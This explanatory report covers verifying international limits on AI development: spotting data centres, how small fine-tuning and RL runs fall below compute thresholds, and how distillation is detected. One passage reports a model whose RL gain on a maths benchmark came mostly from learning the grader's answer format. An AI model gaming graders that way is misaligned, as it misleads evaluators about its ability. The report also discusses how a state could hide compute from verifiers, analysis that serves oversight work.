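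Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about detecting sites above 10 megawatts. They cite an automatic image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Larger sites are easier to recognise because a 10-megawatt facility typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building, while a 1-megawatt facility can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. However, this is only one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and a high success rate on known data centres doesn't show how many factories the classifier would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country. They also think a determined state might be able to hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although this would be difficult at the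 top of that range.

### Checking what operators say

Images are especially useful for checking specific statements. Khazna, the company building the Ajman site, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from earlier that month, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

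Permits and utility records provide a separate check on a site's size. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest sites it can be much lower. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates from different kinds of evidence, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts.

Aerial and satellite images can show when an operator breaks the rules. xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and satellite images from October showed 12. In Mississippi, Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from May 2026, while the state regulator had confirmed 46. These disputes were about air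 pollution, but an inspector could compare a treaty declaration with the equipment on the ground in the same way.

A site that generates its own power with turbines may barely appear in grid records. If the grid supplies the site, the utility can easily notice a constant demand of 10 megawatts, but that demand could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Grid records and observation of buildings work better together, because unexplained demand is a reason to look at the building, and investigators who notice an unusual building can ask the utility how much power it draws.

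Outsiders can often tell whether a finished building is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Water vapour above the cooling towers later suggested that the first building was still working. Thermal images are more direct evidence. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's 3.5-metre resolution images show when a site starts up and which chillers and substations are under load. SatVu is selling these images to investors, and its claim that they work in any weather is doubtful because thick cloud also blocks infrared light.

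SatVu's example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the mine uses 700 megawatts, more than most AI data centres, and turns that electricity into heat just as they do. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, but that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

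### Chips and people

Sales records can put an upper limit on how much computing capacity is unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. That is a loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million is about twice the number of chips in Colossus 2. The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone at about 2 million H100-equivalents.

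Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Google divides its own among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore puts Google DeepMind's share in December 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the total capacity of Colossus 2.

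Customs and bank records can help find chips that are missing from sales figures. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge of chip imports into a region whose declared data centres couldn't use them all, and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases. Neither method would reveal much about chips that a country makes itself or already has.

People who work at a site can tell a verifier what the chips are doing, which can't be learned directly from the other evidence. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people's reports of misconduct at Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement with the commission, and they received $83 million. Baker and colleagues add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whistleblowers could be effective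 even if a developer split its work over fairly small clusters. But somebody has to know about the violation and be willing and able to report it. A government breaking an agreement could prevent its employees from contacting the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

### From a building to a run

If all this evidence is sound, a verifier knows roughly how much computation a site could do, which can rule out some violations. At 40% utilisation, Horinger's chips would take about a year to do 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban training. A run of that size could not have finished there in six months without also using other sites or using the chips more efficiently. But Horinger could exceed MIRI's limit in less than nine hours, and a verifier couldn't tell from its capacity whether it had.

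A large site isn't good evidence of a large run either, since final training runs took less than a quarter of the research computing budget at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing costs, $141 million and $216 million, when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To estimate what these companies spent on final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's estimated FLOP into chip-hours at a plausible utilisation, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each spending period with models released about three months later, because companies pay for training before a model comes out. For the third company, OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate that final runs took roughly $500 million of the $5 billion spent on research computing.

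These percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models from the final runs lowers the company's share from 22.6% to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher. But Denain and Wu count post-training as part of a final run, so pretraining alone took a smaller share of the money. Three companies are a small sample, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main use of research computing at any of them.

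Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between research and serving users. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about a twentieth of the total.

Outsiders can't reliably infer the size of a company's final training runs from its computing budget. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

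It is also often unclear who is using a data center. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool, all use Colossus 2. Epoch AI can give the diameter of the cooling fans at Google's Omaha site, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. Rental agreements are often secret, and an operator can divide a site between customers or change what its chips do without altering anything outside the building.

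Pretraining, post-training and serving users can look the same from above because they need the same visible equipment. All three can run on the same chips, which turn electricity into heat whatever they are calculating. The operator builds enough cooling for the site's peak load, so counting the chillers shows how much heat the site can remove, but not which workload produces it. A thermal image might show that a building is running at 70% of its capacity, which is ordinary for any AI data centre. A power meter might detect differences in how the load changes from second to second, but a satellite takes pictures too infrequently to capture them.

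Internet traffic doesn't settle whether a site is training a model. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site, while traffic in and out is modest and intermittent. A chatbot exchanges data with its users constantly, but a site that serves users while training a model will show that traffic too. Satellite images of New Carlisle could show the same fans turning before and during Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining if the company kept the chips busy with other work.

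## What small fine-tuning and reinforcement learning budgets achieve

A developer who already has a good pretrained model can improve it with a run far too small to show up in satellite images, utility records or chip sales. The best-known examples date from early 2025 and use models that are now well behind the frontier, but they still show how little computation can produce a large gain.

### A thousand examples and 26 minutes

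In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

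The competition score reached 56.7% without any more training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This method uses extra computation at inference, so a rule based only on training computation would not count it.

At 40% utilisation, the training run took about

$$16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 1{,}560\ \text{seconds} \approx 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

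MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, the lowest in any of the treaty proposals, is a thousand times the compute this run used. The run's sixteen H100s are the most that MIRI would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they drew about 22 kilowatts and used 10 kilowatt-hours. Many public charging posts for electric cars in Europe supply the same power, and 10 kilowatt-hours would take a car about 50 kilometres. The main pretraining phase of Olmo 3, a model of the same size, used roughly 140,000 times as much energy as this run.

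The 26 minutes don't include the work of choosing the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had Gemini answer them, and discarded those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long solutions. The selection mattered a great deal, because 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool gave only 36.7% on AIME 2024. Training on the whole pool took 394 H100-hours instead of 7 and gave 53.3%, but the difference from the small run's score could easily be chance. The researchers published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the training without repeating the selection.

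Less than a week later, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported an even larger gain with the same starting model, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% after training on 817 examples. Ye and colleagues selected the hardest and most varied problems from tens of millions, and took the solutions from human experts and from models such as DeepSeek-R1. The two papers report different starting scores for the same model, probably because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomised attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues made one attempt with the randomness turned off. Such gains are therefore hard to compare between papers.

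### Reinforcement learning for eight dollars

RL can train a model on problems without worked solutions, as long as a program can check the answers. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used RL with LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran both the rollouts and the weight updates on two L40S chips, which are smaller and cheaper than H100s. Training the best model cost about $8 at roughly $1 per chip-hour, so it took about four hours. Each chip's maximum power is 350 watts, so the pair drew at most 700 watts, less than a typical hair dryer.

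The model's average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. This gain somewhat overstates the method's effect, because Wang and colleagues saved the model at several points during training and reported the version that scored best on those benchmarks. The starting model had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, so the $8 covered only the last stage of training. The paper's experiments cost $526 in total.

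Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with a handful of numbers:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}, \qquad R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of the original weights W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many layers can share. After training 13 of these numbers, 26 bytes in total, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

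The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two different scores for the model before this training, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. The gain is 15 points by the first figure and about 3 by the second. The results on harder tests are more convincing. The average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

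Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to store the many details in a worked solution that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. In RL, each attempt is only marked right or wrong, so the model has far less to store.

Even when a run trains only 13 parameters, the full model has to generate every rollout, and the error signal has to pass back through its layers. For the harder benchmarks, the model trained on 8,523 problems three times, with eight rollouts per problem each time. At up to 4,096 tokens for each problem and answer combined, the run used at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the rollouts and 4 for LoRA training. The number of parameters trained is therefore a poor guide to both the computation used and the ability gained.

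| Model | Starting model | Training data | Computation | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions | About 10¹⁹ FLOP | 26.7%, 50.0% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 solutions | At most 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per pass through the data | 16.5%, 57.1% |
| Tina | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7,000 problems, about half of them used | Less than 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23.3%, 43.3% |
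| TinyLoRA, 13 parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8,523 problems | At most 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.3%, 16.0% |

The LIMO figure assumes that every example filled the 16,384 tokens allowed, and the Tina figure assumes that both chips ran at their peak rate throughout, so the true values are probably well below both figures.

Ordinary specialised work uses a similar amount of compute. *Technical Report* (2025) describes teaching Qwen models to write Q, a niche programming language. The 32-billion-parameter version trained for 15 hours on eight H100s, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Models of every size improved. *m1* (2025) applies the s1 recipe to medical questions and reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model took a few hours on 16 H100s. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), each round of fine-tuning a small coding model took at most about 20 minutes on a single workstation chip.

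### The ledger of a larger project

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Gnani.AI, built a model for English and eight Indian languages. Their account shows how small runs fit into the making of a finished model, which individual experiments don't. The company started from NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, so training takes much less compute. It continued the pretraining on text rich in Indian languages, then did supervised fine-tuning and finally RL. It used H200 chips, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as H100s but more memory.

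| Stage | Chip-hours | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase of continued pretraining | 25,147 | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Two later phases of continued pretraining | 9,965 | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | 1.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 | 1–5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The computation figures are based on processing rates that Raj and colleagues measured, except the RL figure, which is based on an assumed utilisation of 5–20%. The ledger excludes tests, discarded runs and experimental versions, so the whole project used more computation than it shows.

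Supervised fine-tuning here took about two thirds as many chip-hours as the main pretraining phase, and on its own it would have needed approval under MIRI's agreement. The total of about 5 × 10²² FLOP is half of what MIRI would allow for post-training an existing model. RL took only 1.4% of the chip-hours and would have fallen below the monitoring threshold by a factor of roughly 20 to 70. It used about one megawatt-hour of energy, a little more than an average American home uses in a month.

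Yet during those 763 hours, scores rose from 48.7% to 84.8% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 38.2% to 65.0% on GPQA Diamond, and from 51.4% to 61.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The score on the 2025 AIME rose only from 72.9% to 74.4%.

Raj and colleagues looked into the MATH result and found that the model had mostly learned to put its final answer in a box, where the grader looks for it. The model boxed its answer to 2,911 of the 5,000 problems before RL and 4,612 after. Its boxed answers were right 86.4% of the time before RL and 92.2% after. They calculate that the change in format accounts for 81–83% of the improvement, or 94% if the hidden reasoning is removed before counting boxes. A regulator who saw only the benchmark scores might overestimate how much a tiny run had improved the model's mathematical ability.

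### Drawing out old abilities or adding new ones

That result fits a common explanation of why small runs work, which is that they only draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues think their starting model had seen so much reasoning in its pretraining data that 1,000 examples were enough to activate its ability to reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the format of good reasoning without changing the model's knowledge. Morris and colleagues add that the model may mainly be learning to write longer answers, which is known to help in mathematics.

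Ye and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning an older Qwen model on the same 817 examples. The older model had the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one, but its pretraining data contained less high-quality material on mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024, below the 16.5% that the newer model had scored before any fine-tuning, so the examples didn't make up for weaker pretraining.

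But larger runs often add a lot more, so small runs don't always draw out everything a model can do. When Morris and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, training 196 parameters raised its average from 37.2% to 43.7%, while training all of them raised it to 59.5%. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 50.0%, while another model with 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek distilled from R1 on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%. Epoch AI gives the still larger example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the same competition rose from about 10% to 71% through RL that used a fifth as much computation as pretraining.

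These results still don't prove that training added something new. A longer run might simply draw out more of what was there. One way to separate the two explanations is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL then makes the model succeed on most attempts, it has made an existing ability reliable. If the original model never succeeds however often it tries, the case that RL added a new ability is stronger.

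In a similar test, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the model they had started with and took the most common one, but this still did not match the fine-tuned model. However, a majority vote can miss ability that the starting model already has, because a right answer that appears in only 5% of attempts will usually lose to a more common wrong one.

Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can overstate a model's ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts. A fair test would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

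The distinction matters less for safety, because making an existing skill more reliable could be enough to turn a model that was useless for a dangerous task into one that could do it. If a task takes 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it, a model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish 36% of the time.

What to control depends partly on whether small runs add new abilities or mostly draw out those learned in pretraining. If they mostly draw out existing abilities, a limit on pretraining also limits what later fine-tuning can achieve, though it would do nothing about strong open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If RL can keep adding abilities, a limit on pretraining gives less protection, and the size of later runs matters more.

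### How far the gains reach

Most of the striking results come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains spread to other subjects by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on over 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to competitions, but barely improved at programming or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

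The gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions seem to have carried over to other kinds of tasks more than the gains from RL did. Ye and colleagues' model improved from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA Diamond, and did much better on mathematics exams in Chinese even though none of its 817 training examples was in Chinese. This is possibly because a model learns a general habit of long, careful reasoning from full solutions, while the RL runs rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

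RL can also damage abilities it doesn't reward. In the Gnani project, RL rewarded correct answers but not answering in the right language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and the score fell by more than half. An unreleased version that was also rewarded for using the right language scored well above the starting model on this test, but it solved only 12.2% of the problems in a software repair benchmark, compared with 22.8% for the released model.

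Results also depend on the starting model. In the TinyLoRA experiments, Meta's Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, so part of its apparent learning may be recall. Muennighoff and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that overlapped with their tests, but Qwen2.5's pretraining data could still have included problems from the 2024 AIME, which took place months before Alibaba released the model.

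The 2025 AIME is a cleaner check because it took place after the release of the model that Wang and colleagues started from. Their best model solved 8 of its 30 problems, up from 5 before training. On the 2024 exam, the score rose from 7 to 13. With so few problems, the difference between the two gains could be chance, but contamination would also produce a larger gain on the older exam.

Contamination can't explain everything, though. Tan and colleagues found that the same formula described the effect of RL on both Qwen and Llama models:

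$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

L is the model's error rate on test problems, C is the computation used for RL, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level, and K_max and N₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of computation therefore cuts the error rate by the same percentage. The cut is larger for bigger models, but it grows little beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller Qwen models and used it to predict accurately how fast the largest would learn.

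A developer doesn't need many problems for this either. With the total amount of training held fixed, training on the same problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using fresh ones. At 100 repetitions the models began to overfit, fitting the repeated problems at the expense of performance on new ones.

### When small runs add up

A thousand runs the size of s1 would together reach MIRI's monitoring threshold, but each would fall far below it under a rule that counted runs separately. These experiments measured single runs or one fixed sequence of stages, so they don't directly show whether the gains from hundreds of small runs would accumulate into something dangerous.

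There are reasons to expect the gains from separate runs to accumulate somewhat. Each stage of the Gnani model built on the one before, and runs in different subjects could add different skills. LoRA makes this easier because a developer can store the added matrices for each skill separately and switch between them, so one run doesn't damage another's results.

Other evidence suggests that the combined gain from many small runs would be well below the sum of their separate gains. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, a tenth run in the same subject would add much less than the first. Because gains in mathematics transfer weakly to programming and science, a developer would need separate runs, problems and graders for each subject. A model can also benefit only once from learning to box an answer or to write at greater length. The most likely result of many small runs is a model that has improved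 in several specialities, which could still be serious if one of them were dangerous.

At Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the s1 run would cost between $10 and $21. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such runs individually would be hopeless, because the verifier would have to find a dangerous run among all the ordinary jobs of that size, and its power use, duration and number of chips would barely distinguish it from them.

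## Distillation and its two separate traces

The s1 distillation took two steps at separate sites. A Gemini model on Google's servers wrote the worked solutions, and a 26-minute run elsewhere then fine-tuned a model on them. A verifier would have seen a customer asking questions at Google's site and a small fine-tuning run at the other.

### What the student learns from

In the simplest form of distillation, the developer trains the student by supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher model wrote. This requires only the teacher's answers, which anyone who can use the teacher's service can collect.

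An older form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, uses more information. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The student learns to match all of these probabilities, instead of only the token that the teacher happened to pick. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's p_T:

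$$\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Commercial services provide probabilities for at most a few likely tokens, so this form of distillation usually requires the teacher's weights.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades them. The student gets corrections for its own mistakes, which may never come up in the teacher's text. The most detailed version uses the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote, and again usually needs the teacher's weights. A coarser version, in which the teacher gives each whole attempt a mark, needs only access to a service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Anthropic's Claude models to mark answers against a rubric, with the marks serving as the reward for RL.

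A developer with an open-weight teacher can use any of these methods on its own chips.

### The computation at each end

DeepSeek's own distilled models make a good worked example. In January 2025, the company used about 800,000 samples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1 or an earlier version of it, to fine-tune six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Suppose that the teacher wrote all the samples, that they averaged 5,000 tokens, and that each student went through them twice. Generating the 4 billion tokens would take

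$$2 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 4 \times 10^{9} \approx 3 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and training the 32-billion-parameter student would take

$$6 \times 32 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The total of 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP is less than a fifth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. The student started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Pretraining that model on the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba reports would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,900 times as much as the distillation.

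Generating the data and training the student differ less in chip time than in arithmetic, because inference uses chips less efficiently. At 40% utilisation, training the student takes 45 H100-days, so 64 chips could finish it in 17 hours. Generating the data takes about 35 H100-days at 10% utilisation.

Which end is larger depends on the sizes of the two models:

$$\frac{\text{generating the text}}{\text{training the student}} = \frac{2N_T}{6N_S E} = \frac{N_T}{3N_S E}$$

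N_T and N_S are the numbers of parameters the teacher and student use per token, and E is the number of passes through the data.

| Student | Generating the data | Training the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 32 billion parameters | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 70 billion parameters | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |

DeepSeek needed to generate the data only once for all six students. But it sampled several answers to many questions and discarded the wrong ones. If it kept one answer in four, the teacher's share would be four times as large.

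In on-policy distillation, the student must generate text as well as train, and the teacher must be available throughout the run. A verifier with access to both sites might notice that their activity rises and falls together. When the student instead trains on the teacher's saved answers, training can happen months after the teacher wrote them.

### What the teacher's operator can see

Power readings at the teacher's site are useless for detecting distillation. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if each exchange produced 5,000 tokens and the model used 200 billion parameters per token, about 700 H100s at 10% utilisation could have handled that peak. Those chips would draw one megawatt, about a thousandth of the capacity of Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, and they would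 be doing the same kind of work as the chips serving other users.

The useful evidence is in the customer records. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

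To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the information attached to each request. It says that this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The company running the teacher model can therefore sometimes detect distillation before the student model is finished and can be tested.

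Later figures are much larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a letter to American officials that attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave these totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
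|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added. The same report accuses MiniMax and SenseTime, without giving totals. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. If so, its own queries would reveal little about how much data it had.

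Anthropic gives no estimate of how many campaigns it missed, and the ones it found stood out because of their volume. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have sent about 59,000 requests, as many as the whole s1 project, in about half an hour. A customer who wanted only a few thousand good answers would be very hard to detect. The operator can still make the answers less useful to everyone. Claude, for example, now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

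### How good the evidence is

Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders can't check its attributions. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. The American government has supported its attributions in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The document advises AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose usage is far out of proportion to their price.

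However, the advisory contains at least one serious error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither existed until the second half of 2025. DeepSeek might have used them to train later versions, but it can't have used them for the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025.

The most public dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must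 be a world record. The short gap between the releases is a good argument against Fable having shaped K3's pretraining, but a weaker one against distillation late in post-training, because fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of samples can take less than a day.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim. China's Ministry of Commerce also said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-owned Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

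An agreement to limit AI development would also need to address authorised distillation, because a student model is equally capable whether or not its developer had permission to use the teacher. These disputes are about permission, which matters for intellectual property. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the American administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and objects to industrial-scale distillation through fraud or in breach of a company's terms.

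### Traces in the finished student

A verifier who has the student but no query logs can look for signs of the teacher in the student's behaviour. One approach is for the teacher's owner to plant a mark in advance. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest, usually with a different division at each step, and the teacher picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on the text picks up the same preference. If half of all tokens are green, and g of the n tokens in the student's output are green, the test statistic is

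$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

A student that picks green tokens 51% of the time gives z = 2 after 10,000 tokens, which an unmarked model would reach about one time in 44. After 40,000 tokens, z is 4 and the chance is about one in 30,000. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so repetitive text would make the result look stronger than it is. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a stand-in student to design the mark, because the owner doesn't know what kind of model will learn from the text.

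*Watermark Basins* (2026) reports one of the larger experiments on planted marks, with 1,200 students from 24 architectures, some of them compressed after training. Its test needs only the students' outputs. To check the test's nominal 5% false-alarm rate, the researchers tried each of 1,000 keys on 129 combinations of unmarked model and sampling randomness. The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test would work on a frontier model.

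Other tests need no mark, but their difficulty is that all language models resemble each other because they learn from similar text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures the teacher's confidence in the suspect model's outputs, then subtracts its confidence in the outputs of reference models. Without that comparison, a high score might only mean that the question was easy.

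*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem with a stricter test. With about 200 prompts, even models that never learned from a teacher can show a statistically significant similarity to it, so the test checks whether the similarity exceeds a calibrated threshold. It reports distillation only if the result is significant at the 5% level on two separate sets of prompts and both identify the same teacher.

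*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, builds its own comparison group. The researchers fine-tuned some models on the teacher's reasoning and others on independent solutions, scored how closely each one followed the teacher's text, and calculated a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \ln\frac{p(\text{scores} \mid \text{distilled})}{p(\text{scores} \mid \text{independent})}$$

The two groups did not overlap, so a suitable cutoff would have made no errors in this experiment. In practice, a suspect model could be much harder to classify, because it might have been distilled from several teachers and then trained in other ways for months.

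A verifier who used even a good test to screen every new model would make many false accusations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models learned from a particular teacher. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 49 of the other 980, so most of the flagged models would be false alarms even if the test caught all 20. Such tests are better suited to checking a suspicion that came from query logs or a whistleblower.

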